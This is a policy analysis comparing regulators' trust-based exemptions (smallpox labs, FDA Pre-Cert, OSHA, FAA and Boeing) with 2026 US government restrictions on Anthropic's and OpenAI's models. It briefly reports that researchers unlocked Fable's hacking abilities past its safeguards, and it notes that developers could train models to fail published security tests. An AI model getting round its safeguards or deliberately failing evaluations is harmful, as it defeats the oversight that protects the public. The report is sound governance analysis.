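Regulators in other fields have given trusted organisations permissions that they denied to others. Four of these arrangements suggest that regulators still face problems after choosing whom to trust. Two American agencies checked organisations less closely because they trusted them, and rarely withdrew that trust when things went wrong. The two laboratories allowed to keep the smallpox virus have a better record, but their inspectors had no way of finding the forgotten vials that turned up elsewhere.

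### Two laboratories for smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared in 1980 that vaccination had eradicated smallpox, but laboratories still kept the virus in freezers. In the mid-1970s about 75 laboratories had reported holding it, and WHO urged them to destroy their stocks or send them to a few approved centres. An accident in 1978 made this more urgent. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died after catching smallpox at the University of Birmingham in England. WHO had already declined to approve the university's smallpox laboratory as a centre. By 1984 only one American and one Soviet laboratory still held the virus.

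Safety standards mattered in choosing these two, but so did politics, since neither superpower was likely to give up the virus while the other kept it. The American stock is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta. The Russian stock moved in 1994 to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia, which became a WHO collaborating centre only after the move, according to the National Academies' *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999). Ken Alibek, once a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, has written that VECTOR had worked on smallpox as a weapon. If so, that work did not disqualify it from holding the virus.

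The checks on the two laboratories are stricter than the process that selected them. Staff may handle the smallpox virus only at the highest level of containment, both laboratories file inventories with WHO, and a scientific subcommittee must approve research on live virus. In 2007 WHO's member states made inspections compulsory every two years (Domestic Preparedness). According to WHO, independent experts usually visit while the laboratory is shut and decontaminated for maintenance, because they can then enter rooms that are otherwise hard to reach. However, this means they don't see staff at work. A WHO team once judged VECTOR safe provided that staff strictly applied its protocols (UN News' *Safety procedures at Russian smallpox lab satisfy UN health agency*), but a visit every two years can't guarantee that they do.

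The results are good so far. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978. After the latest inspection of the CDC, in spring 2026, WHO (2026) reported no problem that needed immediate correction, though it asked for a plan to deal with smaller ones. WHO stated in its 2017 report on the CDC that the CDC remained responsible for safe storage and that the inspection placed no responsibility on WHO.

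In July 2014, staff at the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda, Maryland, found vials labelled "variola" (smallpox) in an unused freezer. They may have dated from the 1950s, when many laboratories worked with the virus, according to Popular Science's *Smallpox Discovered In An Old Lab Freezer*. The Washington Times (2014) reported no sign that anyone had opened them, but later tests found live virus in two of the six. WHO's inspectors could not have found the vials because they visit only the places that admit to holding the virus. An AI authority that inspected only its licensees would likewise miss unlicensed developers.

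The exemption has also lasted much longer than planned. In 1996 WHO's member states recommended destroying the last stocks in 1999. They have discussed the question again several times since, and both laboratories still have the virus.

Smallpox is an easier case than AI because a laboratory that gave up the virus lost very little, while a barred AI developer would give up a business that might be worth billions. Inspectors can also check vials of virus against an inventory to see if any are missing, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. Even for smallpox, controlling the physical stock is becoming less useful. In 2017 Canadian researchers disclosed that they had built a related virus, horsepox, from DNA bought by mail order.

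### Certifying software firms on their culture

The closest precedent for approving a developer before seeing its product comes from the FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices. The FDA reviews many devices one by one before sale, which suits a pacemaker better than an app that changes every month. In 2017 it began a pilot called Pre-Cert, under which it would clear software partly based on how much it trusted the manufacturer, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*. A firm with a proven culture of quality would get a shorter review, or none for some products. In return, the firm would monitor how its software performed in use.

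More than 100 companies were interested, and the FDA chose nine, including Apple, Fitbit and Samsung. It stopped at nine because an agency needs permission from the White House budget office before asking ten or more companies the same questions.

FDA staff appraised the firms in person and remotely, covering areas such as leadership, risk management, testing and the handling of outsourced work. They collected 250 possible measures of performance, in nine groups that included complaints, defects and security. According to FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), officials learned more from evidence of how well a firm's processes worked over time than from its written procedures.

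Turning an appraisal into a decision was harder. The FDA began without fixed criteria so that it could discover which ones mattered, and the results were too vague to be much use to regulators. It also tried giving reviewers summaries of the appraisals. A short statement that the firm had passed could work, and so could a detailed report, but anything in between left reviewers with more questions than answers. Both workable options have drawbacks, since the short statement requires reviewers to take the appraiser's word and the detailed report requires them to go through much of the evidence again.

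The FDA had planned to compare decisions made under the new approach with ordinary reviews of the same products, but legal limits made this difficult. The pilot could use only one route to market, which few of the nine firms' products were taking, and any special requirements written for a product in the pilot would also have applied to similar products from firms outside it. The FDA also could not require participants to provide extra information, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare.

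In September 2022, after five years, the FDA ended the pilot and said it would need new legislation to go further. Every product had still gone through the normal review, so none had reached the market on the basis of an appraisal instead. RAPS reports that one expert, who had warned early on that the FDA lacked the legal authority, felt vindicated.

New legislation would not have solved every problem. The FDA also concluded that appraising a firm could not replace examining a product's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that such product reviews were particularly valuable for riskier and novel devices. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. With so few products to study, it could not establish whether firms with better cultures made safer software.

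An AI authority with its own statute could avoid the legal obstacles, but it would rely on appraisals in the kind of case where the FDA trusted them least. The FDA could also fall back on reviewing the product, which an authority licensing a training run could not do.

### Workplaces spared routine inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is responsible for about 8.6 million American workplaces, far more than it can inspect. Since 1982, its Voluntary Protection Programs have exempted sites with good records from routine inspections. These sites must still obey the safety rules, and OSHA investigates deaths, serious injuries and workers' complaints there.

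The entry test looks demanding. A site must have had a full safety system for at least a year and no wilful violations in the previous three. Its injury rates must be below its industry's average, although OSHA made that easier in 2008 by letting sites choose the most favourable of the last three years' industry averages. Three to five officials then spend about four days at the site, sometimes helped by volunteers from other member sites. After admission, members report their own injury rates annually, and OSHA revisits those in the top tier, nearly all of them, every three to five years.

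Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined what happened next. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) counted 32 deaths at 30 member sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA was supposed to review each site's safety system after a death and decide whether the site should stay, but its files on the programme contained no record that it had done so. GAO had to ask the regional managers:

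| What happened after the deaths | Sites |
|---|---|
| Stayed in until the next scheduled review | 17 |
| Put on conditional status for a year | 5 |
| Withdrew voluntarily | 5 |
| Not yet reviewed, because OSHA's investigation was unfinished | 3 |

OSHA had expelled none of the 17 sites. One had three separate fatal incidents. Another had ten violations connected with a death, seven of them serious, and stayed in the top tier, which is for sites that successfully protect workers from death and injury.

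The 32 deaths do not show that member sites were unusually dangerous. The programme covered more than 885,000 workers by 2008. If it averaged 600,000 over the whole period, a little under one worker per 100,000 died each year, compared with about four nationally. This comparison is crude because the national figure includes very dangerous work such as logging and fishing, and GAO warned that its list of deaths might be incomplete. A low rate also wouldn't prove that membership made anyone safer, since OSHA admits sites because their injury rates are already low.

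The evidence on injuries is more damaging. In 2007, 12% of members had an average injury or illness rate above their industry's. One site's rate was 10.0, against an industry average of 2.4. Another had been above average for five years in a row and was still in the top tier. OSHA officials argued that the programme worked because members' rates were typically about half their industries' averages. But members supplied those rates themselves, and where GAO could compare them with what OSHA found on site, the two disagreed in 35% of cases. Some workers told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to press them not to report injuries.

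Meanwhile, OSHA was trying to expand the programme and gave its regional offices targets for new members. The number of sites grew from 1,039 in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. Two regions saved time by checking only one or two of the four parts of a site's safety system, until OSHA decided that these checks missed too much.

OSHA accepted GAO's criticisms and promised to evaluate the programme, but similar problems persisted. In December 2013 the Labor Department's inspector general found that 13% of members had stayed in the programme despite high injury rates or citations for breaking safety rules, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*. ISHN reported that 60% of the reported injury rates in a sample the inspectors picked were wrong by more than half. In 2017 the inspector general was still asking for improvements, in *VPP Processes Need to be Improved*.

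An AI authority would have a handful of licensees instead of thousands, so it would have less excuse for losing track of them. But it would also have far fewer incidents to learn from. A factory has enough minor injuries for a bad trend to show up before anyone dies, while the worst AI disasters might happen without any smaller incidents first.

### Letting Boeing check Boeing

For more than 50 years the FAA has let manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying new aircraft, because they know the aircraft best and the agency has limited staff. It expanded the practice in 2005, and Boeing received its current form of authority in 2009. The requirements for doing this work were mainly technical. Boeing's "authorised representatives" had to be qualified to judge whether a design met the rules. They were supposed to act for the FAA, though Boeing paid their salaries. The FAA office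 that oversaw them had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

In 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft from the 1960s. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

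Delegation was supposed to free the FAA to concentrate on novel and safety-critical features, but the FAA relied on others to tell it which features those were. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) recounts that Boeing employees planned in 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised representatives agreed to the plan.

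In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Another representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor readings and repeated MCAS activation, which later contributed to both crashes, but did not tell the FAA about those concerns. The rules did not always require representatives to pass on such information. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

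Democratic staff wrote the House report, which blames regulatory capture, but other investigations were also critical. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA had seriously misunderstood MCAS, even though Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. The inspector general also found that the structure of Boeing's delegated unit did not ensure that its members were independent. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests while the FAA was deciding whether to let the 737 MAX fly again.

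The FAA had earlier tried punishing Boeing. In 2015 Boeing paid $12 million to settle a series of enforcement cases, and risked another $24 million in penalties if it didn't improve. At its 2018 rate of gross profit, Boeing earned $12 million in less than six hours. In 2021 the FAA collected $5.4 million of the deferred $24 million, along with $1.21 million for two cases that involved undue pressure on the delegated staff.

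Congress tightened the rules in 2020 and ordered a review by an expert panel, which interviewed more than 250 people and made 53 recommendations. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* found that by early 2024 Boeing had reorganised its delegated unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish the unit's members through their pay or furlough ranking. Boeing kept its delegated authority throughout, although the FAA took back the job of issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX and returned part of it in 2025.

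Few people propose letting AI developers certify themselves, but a licensing regime could drift towards it if only the developers understood their systems. Suppose that Larkfield AI, the invented applicant, needs fresh approval for any new training method but decides for itself what counts as new. It would have the same reason as Boeing to describe a risky method as a small change to an old one. Mistakes would also be harder to reverse. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash, but they could not recall a leaked model.

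### Scrutiny, removal and small numbers

| Special permission | Who held it | Scrutiny after admission | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping smallpox virus | 2 laboratories | Became more regular | None, despite a recommended end date of 1999 |
| FDA's Pre-Cert | 9 firms | Ordinary product reviews continued | FDA ended the whole pilot |
| OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs | 2,174 sites in 2008 | Routine inspections stopped | Rare; some sites withdrew |
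| Certifying aircraft for the FAA | Boeing, among other manufacturers | FAA delegated more of the work | Boeing lost one task, then regained part of it |

Scrutiny fell in the two cases where special permission saved the regulator work. OSHA could skip inspections at member sites, and the FAA could use Boeing's engineers instead of hiring more of its own. Both agencies therefore had a reason to keep their partners in good standing. WHO had nothing similar to gain from trusting the smallpox laboratories. Lawmakers should treat an AI licence as a reason for more inspection, fund the extra inspection, and never judge the licensing authority by how many licences it grants.

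None of the regulators was quick to remove anyone. Banking supervisors also tend to let weak applicants withdraw instead of refusing them, but this at least keeps those applicants out. OSHA let most sites stay in its programme after workers died there, and the smallpox stocks still exist more than 25 years after the date recommended for destroying them. An AI authority that intends to revoke licences probably can't count on officials deciding to do so after each incident.

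These comparisons are limited because inquiries usually follow failures, so arrangements that worked are less likely to have produced detailed reports. No one ran a fair test of what would have happened without the special permission, either. For example, the FAA might have misunderstood MCAS even if its own staff had done all the work.

Permitted actors are easier to watch when there are few of them, but not necessarily easier to control. WHO has only two authorised smallpox laboratories to inspect, while OSHA admitted thousands of sites and could not keep track of them. The FAA had an office devoted to Boeing and still failed to control it, partly because managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. An AI authority with five licensees could station permanent inspectors at each. But officials deciding how to respond to the inspectors' reports would know that revoking one licence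 would shut down a fifth of the permitted industry.

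## What happens when officials decide case by case?

OSHA and the FAA were slow to withdraw permission from organisations they trusted, but in June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's two most advanced models within days of their release. Officials did this by private letter, without a licensing law or a published standard, and lifted the restrictions 18 days later. In the same month they got OpenAI to limit the launch of a new model.

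All of these decisions concerned who could use a finished model. No official told Anthropic or OpenAI to stop training the next one. The decisions are therefore good evidence of how officials use discretion over release and access, but only indirect evidence of how they would choose who may build.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Whose access it affected |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February to 4 March | Pentagon designates Anthropic a supply chain risk | Federal agencies and defence contractors |
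| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 invites developers to offer models for early review | Nobody's, by its own terms |
| 12 June | Commerce Department requires export licences for Mythos and Fable | Foreign nationals; in practice, every user |
| 26 June | Commerce exempts "trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 requirement | Selected American organisations regain access |
| 26 June | OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 at the government's request | Everyone except about 20 partners |
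| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | Fable's users worldwide regain access |
| 8 July | Government reportedly approves a broad launch of GPT-5.6 | The public |
| Early August | White House finishes its review framework | Unclear, because the framework is unpublished |

### An order that disclaimed licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. A summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), explains that the order directed agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities to determine which ones counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before its early release to trusted partner organisations. The period was 90 days in an earlier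 draft of the order.

The order also said that nothing in this part of it authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. According to an analysis in Just Security, an online law journal, the president could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and the order did not invoke one. The analysis predicted that the courts would immediately stop any such attempt.

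Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, took the disclaimer less seriously. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he recalls that when Trump signed the order, he argued it was really setting up an involuntary licensing system. His prediction held up better than the lawyers', because the government found a power the order hadn't mentioned and withdrew it before any court ruled.

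### Eighteen days in June

On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use its Mythos or Fable models. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

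The government worried that users could get past Fable's safeguards. Researchers had reportedly found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary, according to The Next Web (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, as Masnick (2026) points out in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet, which makes the warning more credible. Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and common to other companies' models.

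Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter didn't exempt anyone from the requirement for Fable. A Canadian engineer at a chosen company could therefore use Mythos 5 legally, while an equally careful one at another company could not.

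The same letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Until then they had needed a licence to use their employer's best models, even at its offices in California. That requirement was the closest the government came to interfering with development, because AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Any authority that restricts "access" should say whether the restriction covers a developer's own staff.

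Commerce withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

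These are sensible things to ask of any frontier developer. But the government asked them of one company, in a letter, as a condition for returning its products to the market. The promise about future models also turned an emergency measure into a continuing obligation. Anthropic's competitors could not know whether the same conditions applied to them.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had shown the model to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, limited the preview to a small group of trusted partners. The Next Web puts their number at roughly 20 and calls this the first American frontier launch under a government-managed access list. According to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in a Chinese business newspaper, officials had to approve the partners one at a time.

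OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had planned an open launch and that what happened instead wasn't "quite the process that we think is optimal". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. The think tank, which is on the political left, argues that OpenAI's agreement was voluntary only in name, because the company had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

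Officials seem to have put pressure on OpenAI, though nobody outside the talks knows what they would have done if it had refused. They could easily have implied a threat without stating one. A regulator that has used a drastic power once can often get what it wants later just by asking, and a request leaves no order for a court to review.

Delay costs developers money even if officials eventually grant permission. Ball points out that a company recovers much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months, before rivals catch up and prices fall. If that period lasted four months, the 18 days that Fable was unavailable would have taken about 15% of it.

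### A test that nobody can read

The order had set a deadline of 1 August for the voluntary framework. On 3 August an official said it was finished, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported the same day, in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

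More than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, went to the White House on 4 August to go through the framework. People at the meeting were reportedly still discussing whether they needed another one to settle details, so the framework may not have been finished. The government told the companies that it would not ask to test open-weight models for the time being. The cyber threshold for covered models was classified. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary shared the work, with no single agency or official in charge.

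The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions*. Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, said the public didn't know, among other things, which models the framework covers or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

A government can reasonably keep part of a security test secret. If it published the exact hacking tasks, a developer could train its model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worried officials most. But these risks don't justify hiding who decides, how long they may take, what kinds of safeguards count, or how a developer can challenge a refusal.

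Ball's main complaint in June was that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get permission. The federal testing body, CAISI, had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos. Senior officials had also dismissed its new head, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the appointment. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which had an interest in faster approvals, but called the government's fears serious and legitimate, and blamed officials who had spent the previous year playing them down.

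Ball wrongly predicted that the government would refuse every request for a general release until it had a safety standard. Fable was back within a week, and GPT-5.6 was approved within two. This is better for the companies, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because officials reversed their refusals without showing anyone what had changed.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result a licensing system in disguise and thinks it is worse in some ways than an open one. Cato dislikes how the FDA approves drugs, but the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds under a law that limits its powers, and applicants get due process. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private. The company said that officials had tested its model beforehand and told the company the model was safe, and that the later justification rested on verbal evidence instead of an expert report.

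Cato concludes that companies that refuse these tests will probably face retaliation. The June events don't quite support this, since Anthropic had by its own account cooperated. They suggest that taking and passing the test gave no protection, which is more troubling for developers.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* partly defends the government, arguing that the Commerce Department may have no tool except private orders to single companies unless Washington is willing to regulate AI safety more broadly. An official who believed the report about Fable on 12 June could not have waited for Congress. That emergency is a good enough explanation for the first letter, but a much weaker one for a framework that agencies had 60 days to write and then kept secret for months.

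### The legal grounds

Lutnick's first letter relied on two powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

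The department has used is-informed letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. But Mayer Brown and Just Security both thought this letter went far beyond earlier practice.

The first difficulty is identifying what the government was controlling. Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, instead of its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, but the letter did not name an item for which Mythos or Fable was required.

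It is also doubtful that anyone was exporting anything. A customer in Toronto sends Fable a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on a server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and Mayer Brown infers that the department lacked this power in June. That inference is weaker than the rest of the argument, since Congress sometimes writes laws to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

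The military intelligence regulation names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign national. Mayer Brown accepts that the reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but it found no precedent for turning that worry into a worldwide requirement.

The letter was withdrawn before any court had settled these questions. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, sued the government on 23 June because its Canadian programmers had lost access. It called the harm immediate and existential and asked the court to cancel the order, according to a Taiwanese report, 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026). Commerce withdrew the requirement a week later, which gave Legion most of what it wanted.

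Anthropic wasn't a party to the suit and had thanked the administration for working with it to resolve the problem. Suing might have taken months, and the officials it sued would also be reviewing its next release. A legally weak order can therefore still be effective if it ends before a judge considers it.

### Punishing critics

Critics of the June decisions accused the government of retaliating against a company it disliked, helping its friends, and protecting the biggest firms. The evidence for these three accusations differs a great deal.

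The most direct evidence is of retaliation, but most of it concerns the Pentagon, which calls itself the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, August 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Pentagon had been using Anthropic's Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that the law had not caught up with AI surveillance.

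On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he said, the department would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

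The Pentagon's reasons deserve consideration. An army that builds a model into its systems needs to know that the model will work in a crisis, and a supplier that decides which lawful operations are acceptable could withhold it when it is needed most. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic could change Claude before delivering each new version, which is true of any supplier that updates its software.

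Lin agreed that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, so the question was why it had gone so much further. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memorandum relied mainly on the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery. The government later dropped that claim, and also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left "trust" as the only factor specific to Anthropic, and the government said it had lost trust partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

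Other facts also suggested that officials did not really fear sabotage. The department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. At the February meeting Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". Just after the ban, officials were still negotiating a contract and told Anthropic they were "very close". Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a proper chance to respond.

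A month later, on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result, ruling two to one that the department could exclude Claude from its supply chain. Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge one of them in that court. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech claim.

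Much of the disagreement was about the word "manipulate". The statute concerns the risk that someone will sabotage a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority read this to include openly controlling how a product works, so the test was what Anthropic did, "not why Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that ordinary licence terms could now make any contractor a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, made much the same point. She thought Congress had been worried about deception, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

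The appeals court said that it owed the department more deference on national security. So its ruling is stronger evidence of who gets to judge the risk than of whether the risk was real. Lin's account of the government's motives is more persuasive because it rests on what officials said and did at the time. At the May hearing, two of the appeal judges had stressed that AI is unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is equally true of AI from Anthropic's competitors, and the Pentagon did not designate them.

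On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that the company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

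After the designation, it is natural to suspect the June export letter too. The same administration had again singled out Anthropic, using a power in a way it never had before, over a weakness that the company said other models shared. Just Security noted that the government had not explained why it acted only against Anthropic.

Several facts suggest otherwise. The letter came from a different department, and the warning came from an investor in Anthropic. Two weeks later officials also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with them. Commerce then lifted its restrictions while the Pentagon was still fighting Anthropic in court, and by August the government was discussing using Mythos for sensitive work. Even the Center for American Progress, which thinks the administration has a history of punishing its enemies, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate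 and that another administration might have done the same.

The evidence of retaliation is strong for the Pentagon's designation and weak for the export letter. A government that had published a standard and applied it to both companies could easily have answered the suspicion, but officials who decide in secret can't prove they were fair even when they were.

The Pentagon case also shows a risk of making trust a condition of a licence. Officials treated a company's public criticism as proof that it was untrustworthy. A licensing authority that examined developers' candour and willingness to comply could easily make the same mistake, and judge developers less reliable the more outspoken they were.

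### Rewarding allies

Evidence that officials used AI permissions to reward friends is much weaker. The Center for American Progress imagines the government naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nothing in the secret framework is known to prevent that, but there is no sign that it has happened. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, but this is poor evidence of a reward because the Pentagon needed another supplier. OpenAI's launch was also restricted that summer.

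Better evidence comes from trade. In 2018 the first Trump administration put tariffs on Chinese goods and let American importers apply for exemptions. Officials considered whether the product was available outside China, whether the tariff would cause severe economic harm, and whether the product mattered to Chinese industrial policy. These criteria were public, but applying them took a lot of judgement. Companies made about 53,000 requests, and officials refused 87% of them.

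*The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, by Fotak, Lee, Megginson and Salas, examined about 7,000 of these applications. It matched applications from publicly traded companies with the companies' political donations and used regressions to control for other differences between applicants. Officials approved about 15% of the applications in the sample. A company that had given one standard deviation more to Republicans was roughly four percentage points more likely to win approval, while one that had given one standard deviation more to Democrats was more than three points less likely.

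For an otherwise average applicant, that is the difference between about 19% and 11%. The more revealing result is that applicants who gave to Democrats did worse, which suggests that politics affected the decisions. If donations were only a sign of a large company with good lawyers, donors to either party should have had a better chance of success.

Donations were not assigned at random, so companies that support different parties may also import different products or have different suppliers. The data cannot show that an official knew about any donation, or that any particular exemption was a favour. The sample excludes small private importers, which made many of the requests. The results also come from one programme under one administration, and officials might be more careful with decisions that could affect national security than with those that affect the price of furniture.

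Still, the study is relevant to AI because it shows how favouritism could go unnoticed in a process with public criteria and written applications. The June decisions had neither, and there were far too few of them for this kind of analysis. To have a good chance of telling a 19% approval rate from an 11% one, a researcher would need several hundred applications from each side. An AI authority with five or ten applicants could favour its allies to the same degree for decades without anyone being able to detect it from the approval rates. Outsiders would have to rely on the reasons given for each decision, which is another argument for making officials write them down.

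### Favouring incumbents

Favouritism towards incumbents doesn't require any friendship or grudge. Regulatory capture can begin with officials simply consulting the companies they know.

The August framework fits this description in one respect. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the large companies at the White House meeting heard the details, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. Larkfield AI, the hypothetical applicant, would not have been invited to the meeting. It would have to design a model without knowing what the government would test, while its larger competitors could prepare for months.

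The exemption for open-weight models spares many small developers from review, but it also helps Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, established companies that support open weights. It is an odd exemption on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw weights once they are published. The review itself fell on the leading companies, which lost sales while they waited. Incumbents gained so little that it seems less likely they had captured the government by June.

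Established developers may gain more from formal regulation. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who still advises the president, had called the November plan for legislation by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "regulatory capture". In October 2025 Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Amodei replied then that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the Californian law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

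That reply works well for small companies but less well for a company trying to reach the frontier. Suppose outside evaluators and the paperwork for them cost $50 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.5% of it on compliance, while one that had just passed $500 million would spend 10%. Some of Amodei's rules would also let today's leading companies influence the standards, because they have most of the expertise officials would need.

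Other parts of the plan would hurt Anthropic more than its competitors. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successors, which would hurt the leading developer most because its rivals could use the time to catch up. The lower compute threshold that Anthropic recommends would also affect it more than most. A company whose only aim was to keep others out would have chosen different rules. It is less clear whether capability thresholds would help or hurt Anthropic. If every developer had to stop at the same level until safety improved, the first company to reach it might keep its customers while the others were still spending money to get there.

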